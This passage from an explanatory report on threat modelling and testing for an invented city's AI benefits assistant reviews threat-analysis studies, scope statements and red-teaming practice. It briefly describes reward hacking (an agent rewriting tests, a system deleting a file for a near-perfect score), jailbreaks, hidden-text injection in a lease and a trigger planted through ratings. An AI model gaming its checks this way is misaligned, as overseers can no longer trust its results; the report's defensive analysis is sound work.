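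Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students considered STRIDE fairly easy and did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

Even these recall figures may be too high. The experts counted a threat as overlooked if it was in STRIDE's published catalog, applied to the system, and had no example in the team's report. A threat missing from the catalog, such as the grandson, could not count as overlooked, however serious it was.

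Later experiments compared two versions of STRIDE. In one version, analysts examine each element of the diagram separately, and in the other they examine each interaction between elements. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier experiment with new students:

| Experiment | Students | Correct threats an hour (by element / by interaction) | Share of reported threats that were wrong |
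|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 110 | 4.35 / 3.27 | 38% / 42% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 | 2.5 / 3.57 | 60% / 57% |

Neither experiment showed a significant difference between the versions in speed or precision, and the small differences went in opposite directions. Error rates were higher in the replication partly because threats without a proper description were marked wrong. One pair of students listed 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure overlooked threats, so their study can't confirm the most troubling result from the newspaper system.

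All of these participants were students, and professionals may do better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied two teams of industry experts as they analyzed a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. One team, of three people, used STRIDE in the usual way, listing threats and then ranking them. The other, of four, used a risk-first version, deciding which assets mattered most and then looking only for threats to those. Each team had six hours.

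The risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. The teams found almost the same number of correct threats overall, 13 against 12, because the STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats. The STRIDE team also listed another 15 threats that were too vague to judge. For one of these, the team wrote only that it could "lose the credentials" and that "the phone can be hacked". The risk-first team spent more time working out how an attack would proceed, while the STRIDE team finished about an hour early.

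"Twice as many" here means a difference of four threats between two teams. The risk-first team had an extra member, although he was a trainee, and most of the researchers had helped design the risk-first method. Tuma and colleagues say that team dynamics may explain some differences in how the teams worked. This is weak evidence, but its direction is plausible, because a team with six hours will miss some threats and it is better to miss the least important ones.

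### What is known about AI systems

These experiments used a newspaper platform, a home monitor and a vehicle updater, so they don't show how much analysts overlook in an AI system. It is probably at least as much, because an AI system's behavior is harder to predict from a diagram.

Von der Assen and colleagues did test people on an AI system, a platform that trains models on clinical data. Four experts first listed 44 threats to the platform. Seven people without security expertise then analyzed it with ThreatFinderAI, which suggests threats automatically. According to the experts, four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little understanding of AI, identified every relevant threat. These results seem much better than the students', but the task was easier because the tool's database of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. Participants had to recognize the right threats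 rather than think of them. The experts also could not independently check whether their list was complete.

The evidence for STPA comes from case studies, not experiments. In the study of the sepsis, insulin and storyboard systems, the lead researcher did the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with specialists. This shows that STPA can work on AI systems, but not that another analyst would find the same hazards or that another method would find fewer. The USENIX article says that Google found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to problems, and that each analysis took only some weeks of engineers' time. That is encouraging, but the article comes from people who promote STPA at Google and doesn't give the number of false alarms.

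Learning STPA takes effort. Holthaus reports that only about half of the people who registered for a three-day workshop at Google attended, and that most of those who did never went on to analyze their own systems. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes a more manageable analysis, of a Google program that selects training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the program's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the total of roughly 50 hours of work would be feasible for the invented city.

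### Choosing actors

The students who analyzed the newspaper system had to consider insiders, such as legitimate users, and outsiders, such as a competitor. The experts on the clinical platform considered malicious users, outsiders, administrators and automated programs such as bots. Lists like these are useful but tend to focus on people with technical skills, and the violent former partner, who is probably the most dangerous person in the city's threat model, has none.

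A better way to find the attacker is to start from a loss and ask who could cause it. For each candidate, the city can write down what he wants, what access he already has, how much effort the result is worth to him, and whether he has an easier way to get it. The former partner wants an address, knows the woman's habits and perhaps her old password, and may keep trying for months. A fraudster who wants money could try to plant a backdoor through the ratings, but forging a lease is much easier, so the backdoor can stay near the bottom of the list until forgery becomes difficult.

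Researchers often don't ask whether an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. Gilmer and colleagues made this point in 2018 with the example of an attacker who could knock a stop sign down instead of altering it to fool a vision system. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, makes a similar criticism of research on language models. People can attack a chatbot in plain words, yet a disproportionate share of the research is about algorithmically optimized attacks. Researchers have mostly ignored attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, although these are very common. The talk also argues that it is now more urgent to ask whether a model reveals private information from the current conversation than whether it recites its training data.

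The talk's abstract contains no measurements, but the finding that putting a request in the past tense could jailbreak leading models fits its argument. According to the talk, research on worst-case attackers is still worthwhile. An elaborate attack may take an expert months to develop, but a teenager may be able to copy it in seconds, so the city can't ignore attacks that most residents couldn't invent.

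For a housing-benefit assistant, ordinary conversation is still the place to begin. A worried tenant might spend twenty messages explaining that her friend only sleeps on the sofa, that he is kind to her children, and that she will lose the flat if he counts as living there. If the assistant then suggests leaving him off the form, she may face a fraud charge. She did not intend an attack, and none of her messages would look suspicious on its own.

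### When the system exploits its own goal

The system itself can also be a source of threats because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control.

The law has a simple statistical explanation. Suppose the invented contractor tries many versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the best user rating, r. The rating is the sum of how much the version helps, h, and how pleasant it is apart from that, c, with all three measured as differences from the average. If h and c are jointly normally distributed, the expected helpfulness of a version with rating r is

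r × (Var(h) + Cov(h, c)) / (Var(h) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(h, c))

Here Var is variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies, and Cov is covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. If h and c vary equally and independently, the fraction is one half. A version that rates 10 points above average is then likely to be more helpful than average, but by only 5 points.

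The result is worse if the helpful questions are also the annoying ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for h and 10 for c, with a correlation of −0.8. The covariance is then −40, and the fraction is (25 − 40) / (25 + 100 − 80), or −1/3. A version that rates 9 points above average is now likely to be 3 points less helpful than average. By choosing the best-rated assistant, the contractor has probably chosen one that skips the question about savings, and some residents will have to repay money later.

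This resembles Google's quota failure, in which a program worked as designed from a false figure. But here the ratings may have been a reasonable guide until the contractor began to select for them.

Agents can exploit a proxy more directly because they can act on whatever produces the score. For example, a programming agent that has to make every test pass might rewrite the tests. A different model may take different shortcuts, so if the city's contractor switches to a cheaper one, this part of the threat model needs another review even if nothing else has changed.

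Analysts can look for such threats in advance by taking each measure the system is trained or told to improve and asking how it could most easily be improved without serving the goal. For example, the easiest way to raise the share of forms that caseworkers accept is to discourage households with complicated circumstances from applying. The contractor's stern warning did this by accident, and an assistant trained on the acceptance rate could learn to do it systematically.

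### The threat list for the housing-benefit assistant

The invented city combines the results into one list, grouped by loss. It puts the address first because nobody can undo that loss:

| Invented threat | Actor or source | Loss | How the city found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He logs in with an old password and opens the stored lease | Former partner | He finds out where she lives | STRIDE |
| The assistant asks for her new address while he can read her phone | Former partner | He finds out where she lives | STPA |
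| The assistant never asks about people who are not on the lease | No attacker | A household goes without benefit | STPA |
| The assistant asks for documents until the resident gives up | No attacker | A household goes without benefit | STPA |
| The assistant discourages complicated households | Training on the acceptance rate | A household goes without benefit | Looking for the easiest way to raise the proxy |
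| Caseworkers decide too late | Too few caseworkers | A household goes without benefit | Comparing applications with decisions |
| Huge uploads block the website before a deadline | Outsider | A household goes without benefit | STRIDE |
| The assistant stops asking about savings | Training on the ratings | An honest resident has to repay money | Looking for the easiest way to raise the proxy |
| After a long conversation, the assistant suggests leaving someone off the form | Worried tenant | A resident faces a fraud charge | Choosing ordinary actors |
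| Hidden text in a lease raises the rent on the form | Landlord | An honest resident has to repay money | STRIDE and the asset list |
| Nobody can prove what a resident confirmed | Missing record | An honest resident faces a fraud charge | STRIDE |
| A trigger planted through the ratings produces inflated claims | Organized fraudsters | None of the three | The asset list |

The last threat doesn't fit because it would harm the city's benefit budget, which nobody mentioned when the council listed the losses. The city now adds a fourth loss, paying benefits to people who are not owed them. This creates a conflict, because the obvious protection against fraud is to ask every applicant for more documents, and the list already includes a resident who gives up because of such requests.

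## Stating what is unclear, incomplete and not guaranteed

A resident who reads the invented city's list of twelve threats can't tell which of them the city promises to withstand, or how it would treat a thirteenth. Hall and colleagues say that anyone who thinks of a threat should be able to read a concise section of the system's specification and "straightforwardly ascertain whether and how it is in scope". They consider naming a few things that are out of scope only a first step, and concede that the full goal is complex and that nobody will reach it overnight.

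### In, out or undetermined

A guarantee has the form "property P holds for every threat in set T while conditions C hold". A threat is in scope if its success would prove the guarantee false. To find out, a reader can imagine the threat succeeding and ask three things:

- Does the threat belong to T?
- Do the conditions C hold?
- Does P fail?

A threat is in scope if all three answers are yes and out of scope if any answer is no. Under the guarantee for image classifiers, the answer is nearly always definite, because a change of 7 steps to a pixel is within the limit and a change of 9 is not.

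Suppose the invented city writes instead that "the assistant protects applicants' addresses from unauthorized people as long as accounts are secure". A man then logs in to his former partner's account and gets the assistant to tell him the name of her street, but not the house number. He set up the account for her two years ago, and she never told the city to remove him, so it is unclear whether he is "unauthorized". The password is her dog's name, so it is unclear whether the account was "secure". It is also unclear whether a street without a number counts as an address. Because none of these questions has a definite yes or no answer, scope needs a third value, undetermined, for threats where at least one answer is unclear and none is no.

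A vague word is harmless when another part of the guarantee already rules the threat out. If the woman had posted her password on a public web page, the account would plainly not have been secure, whatever "unauthorized" meant. The words to fix first are therefore those whose meaning affects the outcome of real cases.

The city could guarantee that the assistant's replies never contain the street, house number or postcode of an address in a resident's file, no matter who is typing. If the man succeeded, the guarantee would be false, so the threat would now be in scope.

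A precise definition can also be wrong. The city could settle every dispute about who belongs to a household by defining it as the people named on the lease. But that would exclude the grandson who stays from Thursday to Sunday, even though nobody has decided that he shouldn't count. Until someone decides whether he does, the accurate value is "undetermined".

### Five things to keep apart

A threat can be undetermined or out of scope for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. A threat model should distinguish at least these five, for which the model sentences are invented:

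| Kind | Meaning | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | A rule exists, but people dispute what it means | "Caseworkers disagree about when a regular overnight guest becomes a partner whose income counts." |
| Incomplete | No rule covers the case | "The rulebook does not say whether a child who stays for part of the week counts toward the household." |
| Conditional | The guarantee holds only under an assumption | "Residents get a decision within four weeks as long as caseworkers keep up with new applications." |
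| Excluded | The city knows about the threat and does not cover it | "The assistant does not check whether a lease is genuine." |
| Unexamined | Nobody has looked | "Nobody has tested conversations of more than thirty messages." |

Someone has to decide what an unclear rule means, whereas an incomplete one needs a new rule. Conflicts between two rules, like those Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAI's Model Spec, also count as incompleteness because the text gives no usable answer.

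A conditional guarantee requires someone to monitor the condition and know what to do when it no longer holds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a self-driving car needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of the conditions it was designed for.

Readers are most likely to confuse excluded threats with unexamined ones, since the developer guarantees protection against neither. An exclusion implies that somebody considered the threat, so a reader may infer that it is unlikely or that someone else is dealing with it. Neither inference is justified if nobody has examined the threat. A developer who lists untested areas as "out of scope" therefore makes the analysis look more thorough than it was.

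Only the unexamined entry can never be finished, because the city can list the areas it knows it hasn't studied but not the dangers nobody has thought of.

### How a car standard treats unknown dangers

Carmakers have a procedure for dangers they cannot list. ISO 21448, an international standard (ISO, 2022), covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. One cause is a gap in the specification. For example, a car may mishandle an uncommon road sign because the specification doesn't include it. According to the standard, such a gap can be known or unknown at any given time.

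Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to leave as few unknown hazardous scenarios as they can. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the part of an emergency braking system that recognizes pedestrians, describes how this works. The developers explore the system's behavior to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, and deal with each one individually. At the end, they estimate how likely a car is to meet one they missed. If the remaining risk is small enough, they record it as acceptable.

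The number of missed scenarios does not measure the risk, because one that occurs on every wet morning may matter more than a thousand that almost never occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the standard's groups represent how many scenarios there are, not how dangerous they are.

The standard leaves much of the risk estimation to its users. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the risk estimate at release was accurate.

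A developer can say something useful about unknown dangers without naming them. The invented city might write that it accepts at most 2 wrong forms in 1,000 from causes not on its list, and that an independent adviser will check a sample every month. Someone could then show that the city had exceeded its limit.

This works less well for attackers, who can trigger a rare scenario deliberately. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to cyberattacks, so it offers a model for cases like the honest grandmother, but not for the landlord who hides text in a lease.

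Even this carefully written standard leaves some cases undecided. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the term "hazardous event" can be read in two ways, and that such ambiguities spread to other definitions. The standard covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep when he should be supervising the car, but excludes deliberate actions that "clearly violate" the intended use. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car's sensors register a hand on it seems to fit both descriptions.

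### Who decides the open cases

For decades, lawyers and economists have studied agreements that leave some cases open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. It gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

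People leave contracts incomplete for many reasons. They can't imagine every event, or it would cost too much to write down all the ones they can. A court may be unable to verify some facts. Sometimes the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons also apply to an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its actions during training. They conclude that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

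When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone needs the authority to decide. A central result in the economic theory is that the parties together do best when this authority goes to the one whose unwritten decisions most affect their joint profit. For the invented assistant, that might be the contractor, whose many small design choices shape every form. But the result concerns only the joint profit of the city and the contractor, and the grandmother is not a party to their contract. The theory helps to show that someone must decide, but not that it should be whoever can add the most value for those two parties. The grandmother needs a public official who answers to residents to make the decision, and a way to appeal it to someone independent of that official.

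The right to decide also matters little without the means to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that separates formal authority, the right to impose a choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. A caseworker may have the right to add the grandson to the form, but if she has four minutes per application and sees a tidy form with one name on it, the assistant has in effect decided the case. She needs a note saying that the question is open, and time to read it.

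Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that to settle such cases themselves, AI systems will have to learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrong. They discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because the contract also has implied terms that come from law and custom. She can expect her employer, her colleagues or a court to hold the breakage against her. Protecting the vase isn't always right, though. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those same people.

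Language models have become much better at this than the robot in the example. But even a good prediction of what an appeals office would decide is not a decision, and a resident can't appeal to a prediction. The assistant could include its prediction in the note to the caseworker, as long as the prediction doesn't determine the amount.

For each open case, a threat model should state who will decide it, by when, and what the system does in the meantime. Whoever decides should also publish the decision, so that anyone who raises the same case later gets the same answer and the case can be removed from the list of open cases.

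### Do exclusions only shift the blame?

A supplier could use a long list of exclusions as a disclaimer. If the contractor writes that it "does not cover misuse of accounts", the statement may help the contractor defend itself later but do nothing to help the woman with the violent former partner.

There is some evidence that analysts use assumptions mainly to set threats aside. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one online service, which produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. Ninety-one master's students and five experts each had two and a half hours to analyze it. The researchers then worked out what each assumption was for:

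| Purpose of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| To exclude a threat | 58% | 74% |
| To explain why a threat is relevant | 24% | 18% |
| To explain a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unknown | 2% | 5% |

Only about 30% of the assumptions included their purpose. Many were as brief as "passwords are encrypted", so the researchers had to infer which threats the author had dropped as a result. In other cases, the author dropped a threat without giving a reason, such as by claiming that repudiation by the print service "poses no threat".

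About 12% of the assumptions relied on trust in outsiders. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe trust as a way to "externalize the responsibility" for dealing with threats. An analyst who assumes the delivery companies will never disclose a document doesn't have to protect anyone against that disclosure. The researchers also judged 39 of the students' assumptions implausible, including one that payslips and invoices don't contain very sensitive information. About a quarter of the students had made at least one implausible assumption.

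The time limit may have encouraged people to exclude threats, and five experts are too few to support a comparison with the students. Excluding a threat doesn't show bad faith, since nobody can analyze everything in an afternoon. The 30% figure is more worrying, because when an assumption turns out to be false, somebody has to reconsider every threat excluded because of it, which is hard if nobody recorded those threats.

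A reader can easily misinterpret a threat's absence from a threat model. To save time, the study's researchers told participants to ignore denial of service. Someone who read one of the resulting threat models without knowing this might conclude that the service was safe from such attacks.

Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumption and the threats it excludes. They also cite the security writer Adam Shostack's advice to note what happens if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it, and who is following it up. Hall and colleagues say that stated assumptions also let a whole field adapt quickly, and give the example of a cryptographic scheme called SIDH. When researchers broke it, they could say immediately that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption.

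Keeping records doesn't stop a supplier from shifting blame, because it can document an unfair exclusion perfectly. An exclusion is fairer when it names someone who is able to deal with the threat and has agreed to. ISO 21448 does part of this. It excludes attacks on a vehicle's security, but a table at the front refers the reader to ISO/SAE 21434, which covers them. If the invented city excludes threats from people who know a resident's password, it should offer her a way to protect herself, such as a phone number she can call to have staff lock her file. If there is nobody to name, the city should be required to state that nobody covers the threat, since it might otherwise leave out such an uncomfortable admission.

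A threat model also doesn't settle who is legally or morally responsible. The city may still owe compensation for a harm that its threat model excluded, just as a shop may be liable when someone slips on its wet floor despite a sign on the wall.

Leaving exclusions out would make the problem worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say one reason contracts are incomplete is that a party may know about a gap but keep quiet because mentioning it would reveal something to its disadvantage. A contractor that knows the assistant handles shared leases badly has this motive. If the exclusion is written down, the city can at least refuse to sign.

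### Can a list of exclusions be complete?

It cannot, if "complete" means naming every threat that the system doesn't withstand. There are endlessly many of them, and some don't exist yet.

But Hall and colleagues' ideal requires that a reader can classify any threat she thinks of, which is possible without such a list. A short rule can classify endlessly many things. For example, anyone can tell whether 4,718 is even without a list of all the even numbers. Writers of a threat model can achieve the same by describing exactly what they guarantee and adding that they guarantee nothing else. Every threat outside the description is then out of scope, including those nobody has imagined.

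That rule is easy to write but gives people very little information. A supplier could satisfy it with a single trivial guarantee, and a resident would not learn from it that a former partner can open her lease. Known exclusions that could lead to a serious loss therefore need their own entries, even though the rule already covers them. The rule also depends on clear wording in the guarantees, because people who disagree about what "salary" means can't use it to classify a threat.

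The ideal is achievable for guarantees stated in exact terms, such as the pixel limit for images or the rule that a conversation opens only one resident's file. For other guarantees, a reader can expect at best a reliable answer of "undetermined" and the name of the person who will decide.

### Claims in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts the claims in such arguments into types and gives example sentences. These sentences vary widely in how much they leave undetermined.

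One example claim is that a system "is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". It names a use and a setting but no threats, and "acceptably safe" could mean almost anything, so the claim leaves nearly every threat undetermined. The paper treats such a claim as a placeholder for more specific ones. Another type of claim compares the system with an earlier version or a competitor, and it can be definite if it names the measurements. However, the paper's review of 112 studies found that such claims often rely on a baseline without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe, or how much failure would be acceptable.

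Other claims apply only under certain conditions, for example when the input is text typed by authorized employees. Some also state what the system does outside its tested limits, such as stopping or handing over to a person, which makes them close to the conditional guarantees described above.

The most definite claims are about what the system cannot do. For example, a single observed connection would disprove the claim "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints." The paper distinguishes limits that engineers impose from outside, such as a missing network connection, from limits that depend on the model's behavior, such as a trained tendency to refuse. This distinction matters for a threat model because retraining can remove a tendency to refuse but cannot add a network connection.

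None of these types fits a case where nobody knows what the right behavior would be. A team could write a thorough safety case that never mentions the grandmother.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, comes closer to requiring such an admission. It calls for organizations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. This is a sensible minimum, but a risk that is hard to measure is different from a requirement that is undetermined. The invented city may never learn how many women's former partners have used the assistant to find them, yet it can state exactly what the assistant's replies may contain. It could also easily count the grandchildren who stay for half the week and still not know what it owes their families.

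### The statement for the housing-benefit assistant

The invented city publishes the following page. It applies to one version each of the language model, the rulebook and the surrounding software. If any of these changes, the city withdraws the guarantees until the contractor has repeated the tests and proofs.

For adults who apply for themselves in one of the two tested languages, the city guarantees that:

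1. A conversation can open or change only the file of the resident who is logged in, whatever anyone types or uploads.
2. The assistant's replies never contain the street, house number or postcode of an address in a resident's file, whoever is typing.
3. For one tenant with one lease and one salary, the form shows the amount in the rulebook, provided that the resident's answers are correct.
4. Every figure on the form matches an answer that the resident confirmed, and the city keeps a dated copy of what she confirmed.
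5. In the cases listed under 7 and 8, the assistant sends the form to a caseworker with a note that the question is open.

One promise depends on staffing:

6. Residents get a decision within four weeks as long as caseworkers decide at least as many applications each month as arrive. The head of the housing office must act if they fall behind. The city assumes that most landlords will wait a month for late rent.

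The city does not yet know the right answer to these questions:

7. Unclear: when does a regular overnight guest become a partner whose income counts?
8. Incomplete: does a child who stays for part of the week count toward the household? How much rent does each tenant pay when one gives the other cash?

The head of the housing office decides each case within ten working days and publishes the decision without names. Until then, the city pays the higher amount and does not reclaim the money from anyone who answered honestly. Residents can take the decision to the appeals office.

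The city does not guarantee protection against the following:

9. Anyone with a resident's password can open her file, including her lease. Staff on the safety line will lock the lease at her request.
10. Anyone who can see her screen, or software on her device, can read the conversation. She can apply in person instead.
11. The assistant may accept a forged lease, miss a false figure that the resident confirms, or fail to ask about savings. Caseworkers check all three before the first payment.
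12. The website may fail. The city extends any deadline that falls on that day.

Nobody has examined:

13. Conversations of more than thirty messages.
14. Whether someone could plant a hidden trigger through the thumbs-up ratings.
15. How many residents with complicated households give up before they finish.

The city guarantees nothing that this page does not list as a guarantee.

The page is short, but acting on several of its entries costs money. Paying the higher amount while a case is open protects the grandmother from debt, but it draws on the benefit budget and makes payments to people who are not owed them more likely, which is the loss the council added last. The council has to accept that tradeoff openly rather than leave the contractor to make it by choosing a default in the software.

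### Three new threats

Suppose a resident finds a neighbor's letter in her mailbox, copies the case number into the chat and asks the assistant to continue "my" application. If the assistant then showed her the neighbor's income, it would have opened a file other than her own. This threat is in scope because the first guarantee covers anything anyone types. A single confirmed case would prove that guarantee false.

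Another woman has had her lease locked, but her former partner still knows her password. He logs in and asks which benefits office he should visit. The assistant recommends the one on Harbour Road, "four minutes' walk from your home". The reply doesn't contain her street, house number or postcode, so the second guarantee still holds and the threat is out of scope, even though he now knows roughly where she lives. The exact wording that settled the earlier argument about street names clearly excludes this threat, which nobody wanted. The city should extend the guarantee to any reply that uses the stored address to describe a location, and list the threat as a known exclusion until the contractor has built that.

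A delivery rider rents a flat alone, and his income changes every week because an app pays him per delivery. He answers every question correctly, but the form shows less than the rulebook allows. He has one lease and one employer, so whether the third guarantee covers him depends on whether pay per delivery counts as a "salary". The page doesn't specify this, so the threat is undetermined. The assistant also won't send his form to a caseworker with a note, because it does that only for listed cases and nobody thought to list his.

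Once he complains, the head of the housing office has to decide whether "salary" includes his pay. If she decides it does, she extends the guarantee to every rider in the city, although the contractor has tested the assistant only on people who earn the same amount each month. If she decides it doesn't, the guarantee stays true but no longer protects the riders. She can correct his payment either way, but she should ask the contractor to test the assistant on irregular incomes before she extends the guarantee.

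## Testing against the threat model and estimating what it misses

The invented city has written down what would count as a failure of its assistant. It must test the assistant to find out whether such failures happen, and how often.

### From a threat model to a test

A threat model suggests far more tests than anyone has time to run. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision that the result will inform. Testers then choose a scenario, work out which capability or behavior would make the difference in it, and set the threshold at which it becomes unacceptable. The paper's main example is about someone who has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help programmers attack critical infrastructure:

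| Step | Gekker and colleagues' example | The invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow the release | Whether to open the assistant to all residents |
| Scenario | A programmer with no security training attacks the infrastructure operator that employs him | A former partner logs in with an old password and spends an evening trying to get the new address |
| Capability or behavior | Moving from one computer to others on the network while running malicious code | A reply that contains the street, house number or postcode |
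| Threshold | The AI's code spreads and does damage in 10% of attempts | One confirmed reply |

Each choice rules out some tests. The programmer already works for his target, so there is little point in testing whether AI could help him research it from outside. The former partner already has the password, so the city doesn't need to test whether he could guess it.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before testing begins, because a dispute about what counts as dangerous does much more damage after the results are in. The threshold should also be fairly easy to measure, and crossing it should make the threat more likely. The city's address threshold meets these conditions, since ordinary software can search every reply for the three items. A threshold for "the assistant discourages complicated households" would be much harder to set, because people would disagree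 about how discouraging a reply has to be.

Even a clear threshold can be based on the wrong measure. Gekker and colleagues cite an AI system that had a debugging task and earned points for output that matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output and got a nearly perfect score.

A good result applies only to the threats and conditions that the testers tried. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. If a team with lockpicks and rope fails, the bank has some evidence that the vault resists burglars, but none about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. Likewise, if the invented city's testers play the former partner for forty evenings and never get the address, that supports the city's guarantee only for this version of the model, the languages they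 used and the kinds of question they asked. If all their conversations had thirty messages or fewer, the result is no evidence about longer ones.

### Deciding what counts as an attack

Testers also have to decide whether an attack has worked, which is often hard. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and the other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content. Nineteen worked with single prompts rather than conversations.

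Some attacks worked on one model and not on another, or worked once and never again. Sometimes a model refused and then gave the harmful answer in the same reply. One interviewee pointed out that a model asked how to build a bomb may reply with fictional instructions that endanger nobody, and it is unclear whether that should count as a successful attack. Two others were unsure whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics has violated copyright. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

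Ten of the interviewees reused existing collections, and so adopted other people's definitions of harm. They rarely challenged these definitions, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, because he disagreed with how its creators had labeled them. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so teams at large companies may work differently.

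The invented city would have similar trouble if it downloaded a ready-made collection of requests, which probably contains many for bombs and none from a grandmother who doesn't know that her grandson might count. The city can avoid some of the other arguments by writing its scoring rules in advance. For example, it could score a reply as a failure if it refuses and then names the street, even if the same question gets a proper refusal the next nine times.

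### Errors of automated judges

Large tests produce more text than people can read. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run competitions, one of which produced more than two million conversations. Testers therefore often have a language model judge the answers. CSET examined 18 tools that can test AI systems, and over half included AI judges. None had built-in support for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

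Because harm has no formal definition, researchers check these judges against people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five kinds of attack to put 100 harmful requests to four open models. People labeled 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had classed as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. Four other judges were then tested on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

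Errors like these most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 variations of a request will get about ten flagged answers, even from a model that never says anything harmful. One attack in the study used as many as 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

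The coin-flip result applies only to answers that a judge had already flagged, because people labeled no others. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy for judges to classify. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

The housing-benefit assistant gives advice, and judges seem to have particular trouble with advice. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge a chatbot's answers to 300 requests for decisions about people or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The same judges also assessed answers to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. For the English answers, agreement on whether they were safe was as follows:

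| Subject | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and advice | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence, crime and similar subjects | 92% | 0.60 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like the kappa in the Model Spec experiment, measures agreement beyond chance, and the judges agreed about advice no more than chance would predict. Most judges rated nearly all the advice safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

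Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of one judge's verdicts themselves and found that the judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at detecting omissions, such as a missing warning. This weakness matters for the invented city because many of its assistant's likely failures are omissions, such as never asking about savings. The six judges were small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. The city can find out by having a benefits adviser score a few hundred of the same chats without seeing the model's verdicts.

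### An experiment in six languages

Language is one condition that testers often leave out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) reports a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Gaikwad drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, in proportion to its three groups: 50 standard requests, 25 "contextual" requests that come with a passage of background text, and 25 requests for copyrighted material. A translation program put them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model answered in English and these five languages, and a small classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Everything ran on one laptop-class computer in about two hours.

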